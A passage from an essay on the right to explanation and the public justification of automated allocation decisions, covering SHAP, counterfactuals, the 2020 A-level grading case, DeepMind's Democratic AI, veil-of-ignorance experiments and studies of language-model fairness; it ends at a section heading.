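Another option is to build a simpler model that imitates the real one and list the factors that mattered most. One popular method, SHAP, splits an estimate into contributions that add up to it. Petra's list might start from 45 per cent for a typical claimant, add 7 points for her missed rent payment, and subtract 6 for her savings and 4 for her six years at the same address.

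The list can mislead her even if the arithmetic is correct. Suppose that in the real model, savings like Petra's lower the estimate by 3 points for someone who always pays the rent and by 9 for someone who has missed a payment. SHAP averages the two and reports 6. Petra might conclude that without her extra savings she would have reached 48 per cent and still failed, but the real model would have given her 51.

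The city could also justify the system as a whole. It would explain why it pays people according to a forecast instead of their present hardship, and why it sets the threshold at 50 per cent. It would also report how many of the people it refuses later lose their homes, and which groups have gained or lost since the system replaced the old rules. Petra would learn nothing about her own file, but she might find grounds for a complaint that other citizens could share, such as that the rule penalises people on low incomes for saving.

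The Court of Justice's suggestion to Dun & Bradstreet comes closest to a counterfactual explanation. Neither that judgment nor Article 86 requires the city to justify its system as a whole.

### Pleading one's own case

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation* (2022), argues that people have a moral right to explanations regardless of the law. She begins with Franz Kafka's novel *The Trial*, in which the authorities arrest and eventually execute a man who never learns the charge. She then turns to Washington, D.C., where from 2009 the school system used a complex, secret model to help decide which teachers to fire, and the teachers could find nobody to explain the results.

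In both cases, people could not practise what Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy. This covers having a say in the rules, planning their lives to meet them, and holding decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. People need these abilities most in hierarchical institutions that they can't realistically avoid, such as a benefits system. A right to explanation is justified if it protects people's interest in informed self-advocacy better than the alternatives do and its burdens are tolerable.

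To influence a rule or challenge a decision, people need to know the rule and the main reasons for it. To plan, they need to know what generally produces the outcome the institution cares about. A borrower, for example, would need to know what tends to make people repay their loans and which of these factors the lender counts. A counterfactual, by contrast, describes only how the model would have responded to a different file.

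Vredenburgh argues that giving people evidence of unfair treatment is not enough, using the case of Kyle Behm, an American who applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the worst result, on a personality test. Behm had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, recognised possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants would not have known what to make of a red score. If the employers had been obliged to say what the test was for and why a red score counted against an applicant, anybody could have asked whether it was fair.

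The difficulty of giving a useful explanation is a more serious problem. A simple explanation may leave out what matters, a complete one may be unintelligible, and one tailored to each person may cost too much. Vredenburgh proposes that decision-makers describe their rules in general terms and that experts help people use these descriptions for free, much as caseworkers used to help people claim benefits.

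A general description of how an algorithm works can help people challenge its decisions. The Australian government once used an algorithm that looked for overpaid benefits by spreading each person's yearly income evenly over the fortnights of the year. Someone who earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the rest would appear to have earned $1,000 in every fortnight. The government could then demand repayment of benefits that the person had properly received while out of work. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could show that their debts were mistaken without knowing anything more about how the system had handled their cases.

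Vredenburgh notes that this right demands less than public justification does. The city would have to give Petra the rule and some reasons for it, but not necessarily reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept.

### Asking a machine for its reasons

Taylor agrees that explanations are valuable but doubts that people can have a right to them. Suppose a bank's software refuses a mortgage because the applicant has no long history of borrowing. The applicant may want to know why that matters. A long history might show that someone handles credit responsibly, or it might just be more common among wealthy people, which would be a less fair basis. To tell the difference, the applicant needs the reason for using this factor, and software has no reasons. Taylor compares asking for them to asking a cloud why it rained on you.

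The bank may have reasons, but it often does not disclose them. Requiring it to do so would mean that companies and public bodies using such software had to disclose far more than anyone ever asked of a bank manager. Taylor therefore recommends judging automated systems by their outcomes. If a system consistently favours the rich, people can object without knowing why it does so.

The point about software seems right, but it doesn't excuse the people who use the software. The law can force a company to reveal what it knows, as it did with Dun & Bradstreet. Sometimes an honest company would have to admit that it had no reason, because it had trained a model on old records and never asked why a factor mattered. That admission would be very useful to an applicant.

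Judging outcomes helps find patterns that no single applicant could notice, but Petra can't use it to learn whether a clerk mistyped her savings. As with judging a steward by its track record, people who weigh need and desert differently would also disagree about the same figures. Taylor acknowledges that nobody has yet worked out how well a focus on outcomes would protect people's ability to run their own lives.

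### Dependence on the state and on experts

In *Beyond Transparency*, Zeynep Pamuk, a political theorist at Oxford, asks who gains power from each kind of explanation. Pamuk accepts that an accurate counterfactual helps a person get what they want, but thinks it also gives the state more power over that person.

Her example is child protection, where some American authorities use software to estimate the risk that a child will come to harm at home. Suppose the system listed changes that would lower parents' risk score enough for them to keep their child, such as keeping the house clean, giving up drinking, starting psychiatric treatment or moving. The parents would have little choice but to comply, even if they could not see how the changes would make the child safer. Whoever decided which of the many possible counterfactuals to send them would be shaping how they lived.

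Counterfactuals also attribute the refusal to something about the person, which draws attention away from the rule. When people follow the advice, their behaviour fits the model's patterns better, which makes the system look more accurate and makes it harder to reform. Human caseworkers give people similar instructions, but Pamuk replies that people can question a caseworker and argue with the answer.

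The AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to give detailed technical information to the organisations that use them. She also objects that few citizens could interpret a list of model parameters, and that many officials couldn't either. They would need experts, who often work for the companies that built the systems and can choose what to emphasise or leave out.

Pamuk illustrates the limits of openness with Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a model helps staff decide which reports of child mistreatment to investigate. The county published much of its data and its method, commissioned outside evaluations and let a researcher watch the staff at work. The model's designers reported that it had reduced racial bias, and one of the evaluations found no significant bias. Other researchers found racial disparities in the model's predictions, which staff had reduced because they distrusted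 the model. Experts have not settled whether the model is biased, and county officials have not publicly defended their aims and compromises to the families most affected.

She concludes that citizens need what she calls a system-level justification. Officials would have to defend the system's purpose, the measure it optimises, how well its designers trained it to optimise that measure, and its effects on different groups. Citizens could then challenge the officials in hearings, in the press, through protest and at elections. Courts would still deal with violations of people's rights.

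This fits a steward well, because citizens would most need to discuss its objective and its effects on who gets what. They would still need individual explanations, because even an excellent public debate about the steward's purpose would not reveal an error in someone's file. Pamuk says only that transparency can't make officials accountable by itself.

### The exam grades of 2020

In 2020 the pandemic led the British government to cancel A-levels, the exams that largely decide which university a student in England can attend. The exam regulator, Ofqual, calculated grades instead. Schools ranked their students in each subject, and Ofqual assigned grades based largely on how each school's earlier students had done, with an adjustment for the current students' past results.

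Suppose in recent years 10 per cent of a school's history students got an A, 30 per cent a B, 40 per cent a C and 20 per cent a D. Leaving the adjustment aside, a class of 20 would get two As, six Bs, eight Cs and four Ds. If the teachers thought five students deserved an A, three of them would get a lower grade, however good they were. Ofqual relied more on teachers' own grades for very small classes, which were more common in private schools.

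According to Pamuk, almost 40 per cent of students received lower grades than they had expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most. After several days of protest in August 2020, the government withdrew the calculated grades and let students have their teachers' grades where these were higher. The head of Ofqual and the most senior civil servant in the education department resigned.

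Ofqual had published its method, which was much simpler than a machine-learning model. Pamuk argues that people could not have learned from the method alone whether the pattern of grades was a mistake or an intended result. A counterfactual would not have helped either, because students could not change how their school had done in the past. The government's account of its aims did help. It wanted to prevent grade inflation and keep the spread of grades close to that of earlier years. People could connect those aims to the losses at state schools and hold particular officials responsible.

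She also uses the case against Lazar's argument that officials must be able to show they are acting legitimately and with proper authority. The education secretary had authorised the grades, Ofqual had followed rules, and no legally protected group had suffered discrimination. Most people still thought the result unfair, for political reasons that no legal checklist would have covered. However, no court tested whether the method was lawful, so the case is weaker evidence that it was.

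The protests don't fit Pamuk's account perfectly. Students could see the harm as soon as they compared their grades with their teachers' predictions, and the news that state schools had done badly was also about outcomes. Taylor could therefore cite the case too. But students could not have learned from information about outcomes which decision to oppose. Reasonable people could accept the aim of keeping grades comparable between years, since employers and universities compare applicants of different ages. The means were much harder to justify, because a student who was better than anyone the school had taught before had no way to show it.

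### Whether public reason leaves citizens passive

Binns thinks operators must defend automated decisions by standards that all reasonable people could accept. Pamuk objects that this view appeals to a rational standard beyond political dispute, and so makes citizens passive recipients of justifications. She thinks officials may appeal to controversial values, including those of the party in government, and that whether a justification succeeds depends on what happens when citizens and institutions scrutinise it.

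Binns has a fairly good reply. On his account, somebody has to demand the justification and may impose a sanction if it fails, which is hardly passive. Citizens must also work out for themselves what reasonable people could accept, and they will disagree.

Binns's condition also protects people who keep losing votes. Suppose the governing party says openly that its steward favours married couples because God ordained marriage, and voters debate this justification and re-elect the government. An unmarried applicant has received a clear and honest reason, but not one she could share. Pamuk would let her go to court if the law protected unmarried people; otherwise, she could only try to persuade the majority. On Binns's account, she would have a legitimate complaint whatever the majority thought.

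Pamuk could answer that someone has to decide which reasons are acceptable, and that citizens will lose power if judges or philosophers do it for them. The danger is real, but smaller if public reason only rules out some options and voters choose among the rest, as they could with Max's objective. The choice in 2020 between preventing grade inflation and trusting teachers' judgment would then be left entirely to politics.

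### Do reasons make automated decisions seem fair?

*Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024) reports an experiment on how explanations affect people's sense of fairness. The researchers selected 4,250 people in Germany to match the population by age, gender and education.

Each participant read about three decisions by public authorities, about an asylum seeker who wanted to move nearer his sister, a mother who wanted a bilingual daycare place for her daughter, and a student applying for a master's programme. Half the participants saw letters signed by an official, and half saw letters stating that the decision was fully automated. The researchers also varied the reasons in the letters. In the daycare case, one version simply refused the mother a place. Another added that the authority had followed the applicable regulations, and a third described the general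 criteria. The two most detailed versions also discussed her case. One said no place was free at the centres she had chosen, and the other said she could have had an offer if she had considered centres further away.

Participants rated the fairness of the outcome and of the procedure on scales from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged the two ratings. The table shows how much each kind of reason raised this average compared with a letter that gave no reason, after adjusting for age, gender, education and parenthood.

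| Reason in the letter | Human decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| The authority followed the applicable regulations | +0.39 | +0.30 |
| General criteria | +0.34 | +0.48 |
| General criteria, and what would have changed the result | +0.74 | +1.10 |
| General criteria, and what caused the result | +0.82 | +1.22 |

Without individual reasons, participants rated human decisions about half a point higher than automated ones. The difference fell to 0.17 points when the letter gave the cause of the result and to 0.21 when it gave a counterfactual. With either kind of reason, the difference was too small to be statistically reliable in the asylum and university cases. It remained in the daycare case, though it fell from 0.63 points with no reasons to 0.26 with a cause and 0.36 with a counterfactual. Henning and Langenbach had not predicted that individual reasons would help automated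 decisions more than human ones, so that result would be more convincing if other researchers replicated it.

The letters described simple decisions with clear causes. A steward that combined hundreds of factors might not be able to state a cause truthfully in one sentence. The participants were also judging cases about imaginary strangers, and a real mother who needed the daycare place might have been harder to satisfy.

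Even if the result holds in real life, a decision can seem fair without being publicly justified. The sentence about applicable regulations contained almost no information, yet it raised the ratings of both human and automated decisions. In the university case, when a human had decided, it raised them about as much as individual reasons did. Participants apparently responded in part to the mere presence of a reason. They also couldn't check whether the reasons were true, so a false but plausible letter would probably have raised the ratings just as much.

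Participants also couldn't tell from the letters whether the criteria were defensible. The mother learned that no place was free, but not how the city had allocated the places already taken. If the city had given them to friends of the mayor, the letter could still be accurate and participants might rate it highly, though no reasonable citizen could accept the rule. People can also think a justified decision is unfair. The tenant in Binns's example, who lost an advantage landlords had given him because of his religion, might have rated the new system very low.

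Governments still have good reason to care about these ratings, because people are more likely to obey authorities whose procedures they consider fair. But a city that wanted only obedience could get some of it by writing better letters, without changing who receives daycare places.

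## A sharing rule learned from people's votes

Explaining a bad rule in a better letter doesn't make it acceptable, so a city might let its residents choose the rule. Researchers at Google DeepMind tried a version of this in a game about sharing money. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to divide a common fund in whatever way would win the players' votes. They gave it no principle of fairness to follow, so it learned its criteria for dividing the money, and how to weigh them, in training.

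### Three ways to share a fund

Four people play a game together. One player, chosen at random, receives 10 coins every round, and the other three receive equal amounts of between 2 and 10 coins. Each player keeps some coins and puts the rest into a fund, which grows by 60 per cent. A "referee", usually a rule running on a computer, then divides the fund among the players. The coins affect the players' real pay.

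A simpler two-player game shows how much the choice of rule matters. Ruth receives 10 coins and puts in 5. Sam receives 2 and puts in both. Their 7 coins grow to 11.2.

| Rule | Ruth's share | Sam's share | Ruth ends with | Sam ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 5.6 | 5.6 | 10.6 | 5.6 |
| Shares by amount put in | 8.0 | 3.2 | 13.0 | 3.2 |
| Shares by proportion of means | 3.7 | 7.5 | 8.7 | 7.5 |

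Equal shares reflect the idea that everyone has the same claim on what the group produces, whatever they contributed. Sharing by amount reflects the idea that people deserve a return in proportion to what they contribute, so Ruth gets back her own 5 coins with their growth, and Sam gets back his 2 with theirs. Sharing by proportion of means reflects the idea that people deserve a return in proportion to their effort. Sam put in everything he had and Ruth put in half, so his share is twice hers. Under this rule, people answer for what they choose to give, but not for the luck that set their starting sum. Koster and colleagues call the three rules, in that order, strict egalitarian, libertarian and liberal egalitarian.

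As the last two columns show, equal shares equalise only what players receive from the fund, so Ruth still ends with almost twice as much as Sam. Sharing by proportion of means brings them much closer together, although equality is not its aim. None of the rules depends on need, so a player with urgent bills would get nothing extra.

The rules also change how much people put in. In the study, 756 people played under all three. With equal shares, each coin earns the person who put it in only 0.4 coins back, and contributions fell from round to round. With shares by amount, each coin earns its owner 1.6, and contributions rose. With shares by proportion of means, the poorer players learned to give more but the richest player did not. Ruth's position suggests why. She ended with 8.7 coins, but would have had 10 if she had put in nothing and only 9.6 if she had put in all 10.

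### Training on simulated voters

Training the network took far more games than the researchers could have run with people, so they first built simulated players. They trained networks on records from about 4,000 earlier participants to predict how many coins a person would put in next. In the earlier games, the best predictor of someone's vote was their payout divided by their starting coins, so the researchers made simulated players more likely to vote for a rule the more it raised that ratio.

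In each round, the network received the number of coins each player started with, the number they had put in and the proportion this represented. It then divided the whole fund into four shares. The researchers adjusted the network 10,000 times to win more simulated votes against a fixed rival. They chose sharing by proportion of means as the rival because it won a tournament, decided by simulated voters, between rules that included the three standard ones and mixtures of them.

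The researchers' model of voting contained a weighting between rich and poor that they had not chosen. An extra coin raises the ratio by 0.5 for a player who starts with 2 coins and by 0.1 for a player who starts with 10. If both are undecided, the coin does about five times as much to win the poorer player's vote. Parson's formula for Max gives the same five-to-one weighting when η is 1 and one household consumes five times as much as another. Parson wanted a legislature to choose η, whereas the weighting here came from how earlier participants had voted.

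### How people voted

The researchers then recruited new players. Each group played ten rounds under the learned rule and ten under a competing rule, in random order, then voted on which to use for a final set of rounds. The players knew the rules only as referees A and B, and nobody told them how either worked.

| Rival rule | Votes for the learned rule |
|---|---|
| Equal shares | 513 of 776 (66%) |
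| Shares by amount put in | 450 of 740 (61%) |
| Shares by proportion of means | 951 of 1,744 (55%) |
| A rule trained on purely self-interested simulated players | 421 of 736 (57%) |

The narrow win over sharing by proportion of means depended on the starting sums. When all four players started with 10 coins, the learned rule got 64.5 per cent of the votes. In the two most unequal settings it got 47.4 per cent. In the most unequal setting alone, where one player had 10 coins and the others had 2, it got 43.5 per cent, according to the preprint *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022). People liked the rule least when players started out very unequal, and a steward would face its hardest choices in very unequal societies.

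To test whether they needed human data at all, the researchers trained a second network, the fourth rival, with simulated players who learned to maximise their own earnings. When starting sums were unequal, this network paid mostly the three poorer players and neglected the richest one. This favoured three of the four voters, but when real people played, the richest player, who started with 10 coins, soon stopped contributing and everyone earned less.

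The researchers also trained 61 former players as referees and paid them £2 for each vote they won. In games with starting sums of 10, 4, 4 and 4, 62.4 per cent of a new group of players preferred the network to the human referees. The human referees gave poorer players too little credit for contributing a large share of their small starting sums. The comparison was somewhat uneven, since the referees had about an hour's training and the network had trained on a huge number of simulated games.

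### Putting the rule into words

The learned rule gave more back to players who put in a larger proportion of their coins, much as sharing by proportion of means did. But players who put in less than about half got almost nothing. Koster and colleagues conclude that people in such games like rules that penalise free riders, who keep their own coins and benefit from what others put in.

The researchers kept the rule simple enough to describe. They gave the network no memory, so the shares depended only on the current round, and made it treat all four seats alike. They could then plot the whole rule as a surface over two variables, the proportion the richest player put in and the average proportion the others put in. They describe the rule as more complex than the standard ones but "still possible to verbalize".

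In words, the rule might be to share the fund according to the fraction of their means each player put in, but to pay almost nothing to anyone who put in less than about half. Players could understand that and argue about it. But Ruth put in exactly half, so she couldn't tell from it whether to expect about 3.7 coins or far fewer, while the network would produce an exact number. If a steward's operators published the sentence but paid people by the network, residents would know roughly what the rule was, but not how it applied in borderline cases, where they were most likely to complain.

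After voting, players rated the learned rule as more transparent and predictable than equal shares. This is odd, because an equal split is so easy to predict. Perhaps some players' ratings reflected which rule they liked. Either way, people's impression that they understand a rule is weak evidence that they do.

### Whether a majority justifies a rule

Rawls expects citizens to vote on grounds that everyone could see as reasonable, but a majority can exist without any such grounds.

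The most obvious worry is that such a rule could neglect minorities. Koster and colleagues acknowledge the risk of a "tyranny of the majority", but consider it less acute in their game because the disadvantaged outnumber the advantaged, as they do in real societies. However, their model of voting rewards the network little for helping players whose votes it is very unlikely to win. Suppose a player with 10 coins a round would be exactly as well off under the rule as under its rival. According to the model, taking one more coin from her over the whole game lowers the chance of winning her vote from 50 per cent to about 46.5. If the rule already leaves her 30 coins worse off, taking one more lowers the chance from about 1.5 per cent to 1.3.

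The richest player in the game could shrink the fund by not contributing, which gave that player some protection that people with nothing to withhold lack. Under the learned rule, someone too ill to put in any coins would have been treated the same as a free rider and received almost nothing. The game had no such player, so voters never had to consider one.

A second problem is that people may vote out of self-interest. The preprint reports that, of the seven questions players answered after voting, the one about which referee would make them personally better off was by far the best predictor of their vote. Answers about fairness also predicted votes, and the preprint describes voting as "mostly, but not exclusively, self-interested". If Sam votes for sharing by proportion of means because it pays him 7.5 coins instead of 3.2, his vote gives Ruth no reason to accept the result.

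Self-interested majorities can also vote in cycles. Suppose three people divide 12 coins by majority vote. The first two can replace a 4–4–4 split with 6–6–0. The first and third can then replace that with 9–0–3, and the second and third can vote to return to 4–4–4. The researchers looked for such cycles in their tournament and found none, but in general there may be no rule that beats every other.

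Players also gave no reasons for their votes. They compared their earnings under A and B and chose without discussion. In *Deep mechanism design*, a review that shares several authors with the original study, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) concede that training on votes offers "only a limited version of democracy", because it leaves out deliberation, institutions and elected leaders. If a steward's operators told Ruth that her share was small because the rule had won a vote, they would be explaining her share but not justifying it.

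The best reply is that a vote doesn't have to justify a rule if there are already good reasons for each option. Ruth can see the case for each of the three standard rules, even if she thinks one of them is best. A vote is then a fair way to choose, as it is among the rules in Gaus's eligible set. The experiment also treated minorities a little better than majority rule would. The computer chose the final referee by a lottery in which each rule's chance equalled its share of the group's votes, so a lone dissenter had a one-in-four chance of getting the rule they wanted.

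This reply works only if somebody has checked the options first. The network could divide the fund in any way, and training favoured whatever won votes. The rule it learned can be defended publicly on the grounds that people should get credit for effort relative to their means and shouldn't have to support those who could contribute but won't. But the method didn't guarantee a rule that could be defended. The preprint mentions, but doesn't recommend, adding constraints to the training objective to protect particular groups, and it leaves the final decision to human policymakers. A legislature could go further by requiring a minimum for people who can't contribute and making someone defend the winning rule in words before the vote. Koster and colleagues say their results don't support "AI government", and they see the method as a way to design policies for people to consider.

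### Choosing a principle without knowing who benefits

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), Gabriel proposed asking which principles people would choose for AI behind a veil of ignorance, as in Rawls's original position. Self-interest has less influence on people there because they don't know what they stand to gain. Gabriel expected them to choose different principles for different uses of AI. He thought they might insist that advanced AI bring the greatest benefit to the least well off.

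Gabriel also co-authored a test of the idea. In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) recruited 2,508 people in the United Kingdom for five online studies and analysed the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees with help from an AI assistant. Some fields had many trees and others few, and a bigger harvest meant a bigger bonus. Participants chose whether the assistant would collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping people in the rich fields, or help the worst off. Some chose before they learned which field was theirs, and others chose afterwards.

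In the first study, the odds of choosing to help the worst off were 9.3 times as high for people behind the veil as for people who knew their field. The analysis included only 209 people, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2.7 to 38. In two larger studies, the odds ratios were 2.6 and 2.2. If half of the people who knew their field chose to help the worst off, an odds ratio of 2.6 would mean that 72 per cent of those behind the veil did. In the study with the ratio of 2.2, participants steered a figure around a simple video game and harvested the trees themselves.

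The researchers then gave each person a new field and asked which principle they would choose for another, hypothetical round. In the second study, some people who had chosen to help the worst off would now have earned more under the other principle. Of these, 66 per cent kept their choice if they had made it behind the veil, compared with 30 per cent if they had known their field. Among people who had chosen the largest harvest and now stood to lose by it, only about three in ten kept their choice, whether or not they had made it behind the veil. A principle that people still accept when it leaves them worse off has a better claim to public justification than one they abandon once it no longer benefits them.

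Weidinger and colleagues think fairness drove the choices more than caution did. In the first study, whether people mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for 51 per cent of the variation in choices behind the veil, while their attitude to risk accounted for only 6.5 per cent. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because people gave their explanations after choosing, and anyone who has just chosen to help the worst off is likely to mention fairness. The question about risk was general and wasn't tied to the choice.

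Participants also had only two principles to choose from. Most of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups chose a guaranteed minimum, which wasn't on offer here. The largest harvesting bonus was £1.50. The other three members of each group were computer programs, although in most of the studies the researchers told participants they were people. In the fourth study, participants knew the others were programs. Those behind the veil still chose more often to help the worst off, but they were no longer reliably more likely to keep their choice when it cost them.

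In the fifth study, the researchers labeled the principles "Principle A" and "Principle B" instead of describing them, and showed only charts of the results. The veil then made no reliable difference. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that people need words to reason about morality. The phrase "most disadvantaged" in the original description may also have prompted sympathy. Players in the Democratic AI game also chose between an A and a B with no description, so under either explanation, many of them might have voted differently if someone had described the rules.

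The researchers could assign fields at random after people had chosen, but residents of a city that used this method would already know whether they were rich, ill or about to be evicted. The city might come closest to the experiment by having residents vote on rules that take effect many years later, since they are less sure what their own position will be by then.

### Turning trained networks into written rules

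Later work has tried to remove the researchers' influence over the choice of rivals. Tacchetti and colleagues' method, HCMD-zero, starts with a random sharing rule. People play two games under it and vote. The researchers train simulated players on the results, use those players to train a better rule, and repeat the cycle with new people. After about seven cycles, the rule was more popular than strong rules that people had written. Because nobody has to choose a rival, the researchers' views have less influence on the result, but choosing the rivals was also one of the ways people kept some control over the process. The review also warns that participants who know their votes will shape the rule may vote strategically.

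Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, no longer used votes as the training objective. In their game, a planner hands out money from a shared pool, and players decide how much to return. What they return grows by 40 per cent, and the game ends if the pool runs out. Under equal shares, players usually kept too much and the pool ran out. When shares depended on what players had returned before, anyone who returned nothing lost all future payments, and often only one player was left.

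The researchers trained a network to maximise the total amount that players took home, and 40 groups played under each rule. Groups under the network earned about 150 per cent more than those paid according to past returns. Their earnings were also more equal, with a Gini coefficient (0 when everyone has the same, close to 1 when one person has nearly everything) just above 0.2, compared with just under 0.4. The network stopped paying players who kept everything, but only for short periods. At least a third of its games reached the fortieth round with all four players still receiving money, while no game with payments based on past returns did.

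After studying the network, the researchers wrote a simple rule that mixes equal shares with shares based on past returns, in proportions that depend on how much is left in the pool. They report that this rule was more popular with players. For public reason, this improves on the earlier experiment because people could live under the written rule itself, with no hidden network behind it. They could also debate whether it was fair to treat free riders more harshly at some times than at others. But the researchers chose to aim for the largest total, which does not settle who should get it. The greater equality was a welcome side effect that might not appear in another game.

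Oin, Zou and Wang (2026), in *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, applied a similar method to simulated populations in which each member shares resources with its neighbours. Equal sharing reduced cooperation almost to nothing. Sharing by contribution kept about half the population cooperating but left a Gini coefficient of about 0.65. In one type of network, a trained planner raised cooperation to nearly 100 per cent with a Gini coefficient of about 0.3. The researchers condensed its behaviour into two simpler rules. In one, the way a pool is shared depends on how many neighbours a member has, which protects poorly connected members and keeps well-connected ones from accumulating too much.

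Anyone could read that rule, but a steward's makers would still have to explain why a person's number of contacts should affect what they receive. They could say that isolated people fall into poverty more easily and can't get out, which is a respectable public reason if it is true of real people as well as simulated ones. The study also shows how much a "learned" rule can depend on the hand-written rules used to train it. Training failed in all eight attempts without hand-written rules to imitate, but succeeded in seven out of eight when the network could imitate three of them, including a mixed rule from the 2025 study.

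Another approach is to search for readable rules from the start. *An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a system in which language models propose and improve formulas for returning surplus payments to the bidders in an auction. On its sixty-fifth attempt, the system found a formula that economists had already published. The formulas are designed for efficiency and honest bidding, so the work shows that such a search can produce rules people can inspect, but not that it can produce fair ones.

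### Learning from reasons as well as choices

Even a readable rule may not show what people wanted when they voted for it. Someone might favour sharing by proportion of means because it rewards effort, or because it usually helps the poor. Either reason could explain a vote for that rule in Ruth and Sam's case. But if Ruth had put in all 10 of her coins and Sam neither of his 2, the first reason would support giving her the whole fund and the second would not. A network trained only on votes couldn't distinguish the two reasons until such a case arose, and it might then get the split wrong.

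Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Preferences*, found the same ambiguity in people's judgments of chatbots. In one example, a user tells a chatbot, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Two replies both politely ask what this means. The judge preferred the longer one, writing that the shorter one sounded dismissive, partly because it asked the user to rephrase the question in English. A system given only the choice might instead infer that people like detail.

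The researchers built a method that writes principles for an AI system from such explanations. A language model turns each person's reasons into general principles, and software groups similar ones. The model then summarises each group, and the method keeps the principles that best predict people's choices. Half of the final list comes from a separate survey in which people described the values they wanted AI to follow. Safety and fairness seldom come up when people compare everyday replies, so the researchers thought choices alone would underrepresent them.

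Fifty-one people compared the resulting list of ten principles with a list inferred from choices alone. Of these, 41 preferred the new list for themselves and 40 preferred it for governing AI across the United States. The researchers also asked which list a diverse community could reasonably accept, a test they took from Rawls. On that question 25 people chose the new list, 10 chose the other and 16 called it a tie, which was the new list's weakest result. When another 50 people judged the principles one at a time, they showed no reliable preference for either set.

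The experiment can't show how much the written reasons helped, because the new list also drew on the survey of values. Participants often mentioned ethics and safety, which the survey had supplied. Separating the two effects would require comparing lists made from the same survey with and without the written reasons. The principles concern how a chatbot should talk, and nobody has yet shown that the method works for dividing money or housing, where people's reasons conflict more sharply.

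Learning from reasons would still bring a steward closer to public reason than learning from votes, because citizens could read the reasons and dispute them. But collecting reasons doesn't mean that citizens have accepted them. A language model might hide a disagreement when it summarises a group of statements, and the people who wrote them never see the summary. Bell and colleagues therefore treat their lists only as candidates, which they say the people affected should discuss and ratify. They leave the question of how to do this fairly to later research.

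## Language models that allocate and give reasons

The network that learned a sharing rule from votes could set Ruth's share but couldn't explain why it was small. A language model could at least write her an answer. Developers train these models on vast amounts of text and then train them further to follow instructions. A trained model can read an applicant's file, choose between applicants, explain the choice in ordinary words and respond to follow-up questions. Pamuk worried that parents could argue with a caseworker but not with a list of changes that would lower their risk score. They could ask a language model why moving house would make their child safer, and then challenge its reply.

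A language model that allocates resources and gives reasons for its choices looks like a large step towards public reason. How large it is depends on whether the choices follow a rule that anyone could defend, and on whether the reasons the model writes are related to the choices.

### Dividing three things between two people

*Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) gives an example with three goods, say a bicycle, a desk and a radio. Suppose Lena values them at 45, 20 and 35 points, and Karl at 35, 40 and 25.

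| Lena gets | Karl gets | Lena's points | Karl's points | What speaks for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | Desk | 45 | 40 | Neither prefers the other's share |
| Radio | Bicycle | 35 | 35 | Both do equally well |
| Bicycle | Desk and radio | 45 | 65 | The worse-off person does as well as possible |
| Bicycle and radio | Desk | 80 | 40 | The total is largest |

Economists call the first division envy-free. It leaves the radio unused, and the equal division leaves the desk unused. Both people do worse under the equal division than under the envy-free one.

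Hosseini and Khanna gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro ten allocation problems that the economists Herreiner and Puppe had put to people in 2007. They asked each model for the fairest division 100 times per problem. In a problem with exactly one equal division, 32.6 per cent of people chose it, while GPT-4o chose it once in 100 attempts and the other models never did. Another problem included money, which could be used to equalise the shares without waste. In that problem, 55.1 per cent of people found the equal division, compared with 8 per cent of GPT-4o's answers, 2 per cent of Gemini's and none from the other two models. The models tended to choose divisions that wasted nothing or caused no envy. They seldom chose the division that was best for the worst-off person unless it was also envy-free.

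The results changed when the models had to pick from a list instead of working out a division. GPT-4o now picked the equal division more than 60 per cent of the time in each of five problems, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so more than 70 per cent of the time in four of them. Gemini and Llama still picked it less than 2 per cent of the time. If a city had used GPT-4o, how equally it divided its resources would have depended on whether a clerk had listed the options first.

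The models' explanations suggest why. The models often handed out the goods one at a time to whoever valued each most, which rarely produces equal shares. The explanations also contained logical errors, and some misapplied the standard of fairness they named. A misapplied standard is at least easy to contest. If a letter told Karl that nobody envied anyone else's share, but he preferred Lena's, he could show that the letter was wrong.

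Newer models make fewer mistakes in arithmetic, so the 2025 results may not apply to them. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, the most recent being GPT-5.6-Terra. Each model took the role of someone receiving a share. In one question, you are one of four pirates who have found treasure worth $236 to you, and you get a trophy and a jacket worth $73. An equal quarter would be $59. Some questions asked whether the share was acceptable, and others whether you would swap with another pirate. The researchers had ten answers from each of 150 people, and gave every model the same questions in the same order.

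The models agreed with the matching person between 55 and 67 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random guessing on a yes-or-no question. Phi-4 scored highest, at 67 per cent, while the much larger GPT-5.6-Terra reached 61 per cent. Agreement was best for very small and very large shares, where people also agreed with one another. Some of the models' shortfall therefore reflects disagreement among people, which would prevent any model from agreeing perfectly.

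More troubling for a steward, the written reasoning of three of the models showed that their choice of criterion depended more on the question's wording than on the properties of the division. When the models could see everyone's share, they compared their own with an equal quarter or checked for envy if asked whether it was acceptable, but considered how they could gain if asked about swapping. If a steward behaved like this, an official could change its allocation criterion by rephrasing an instruction, perhaps without noticing.

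The study has limits as evidence about stewards because judging your own share is different from allocating things to others, and because Han and colleagues left out need and merit. Neither study covers the newest models, such as Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

### Choosing between two kidney patients

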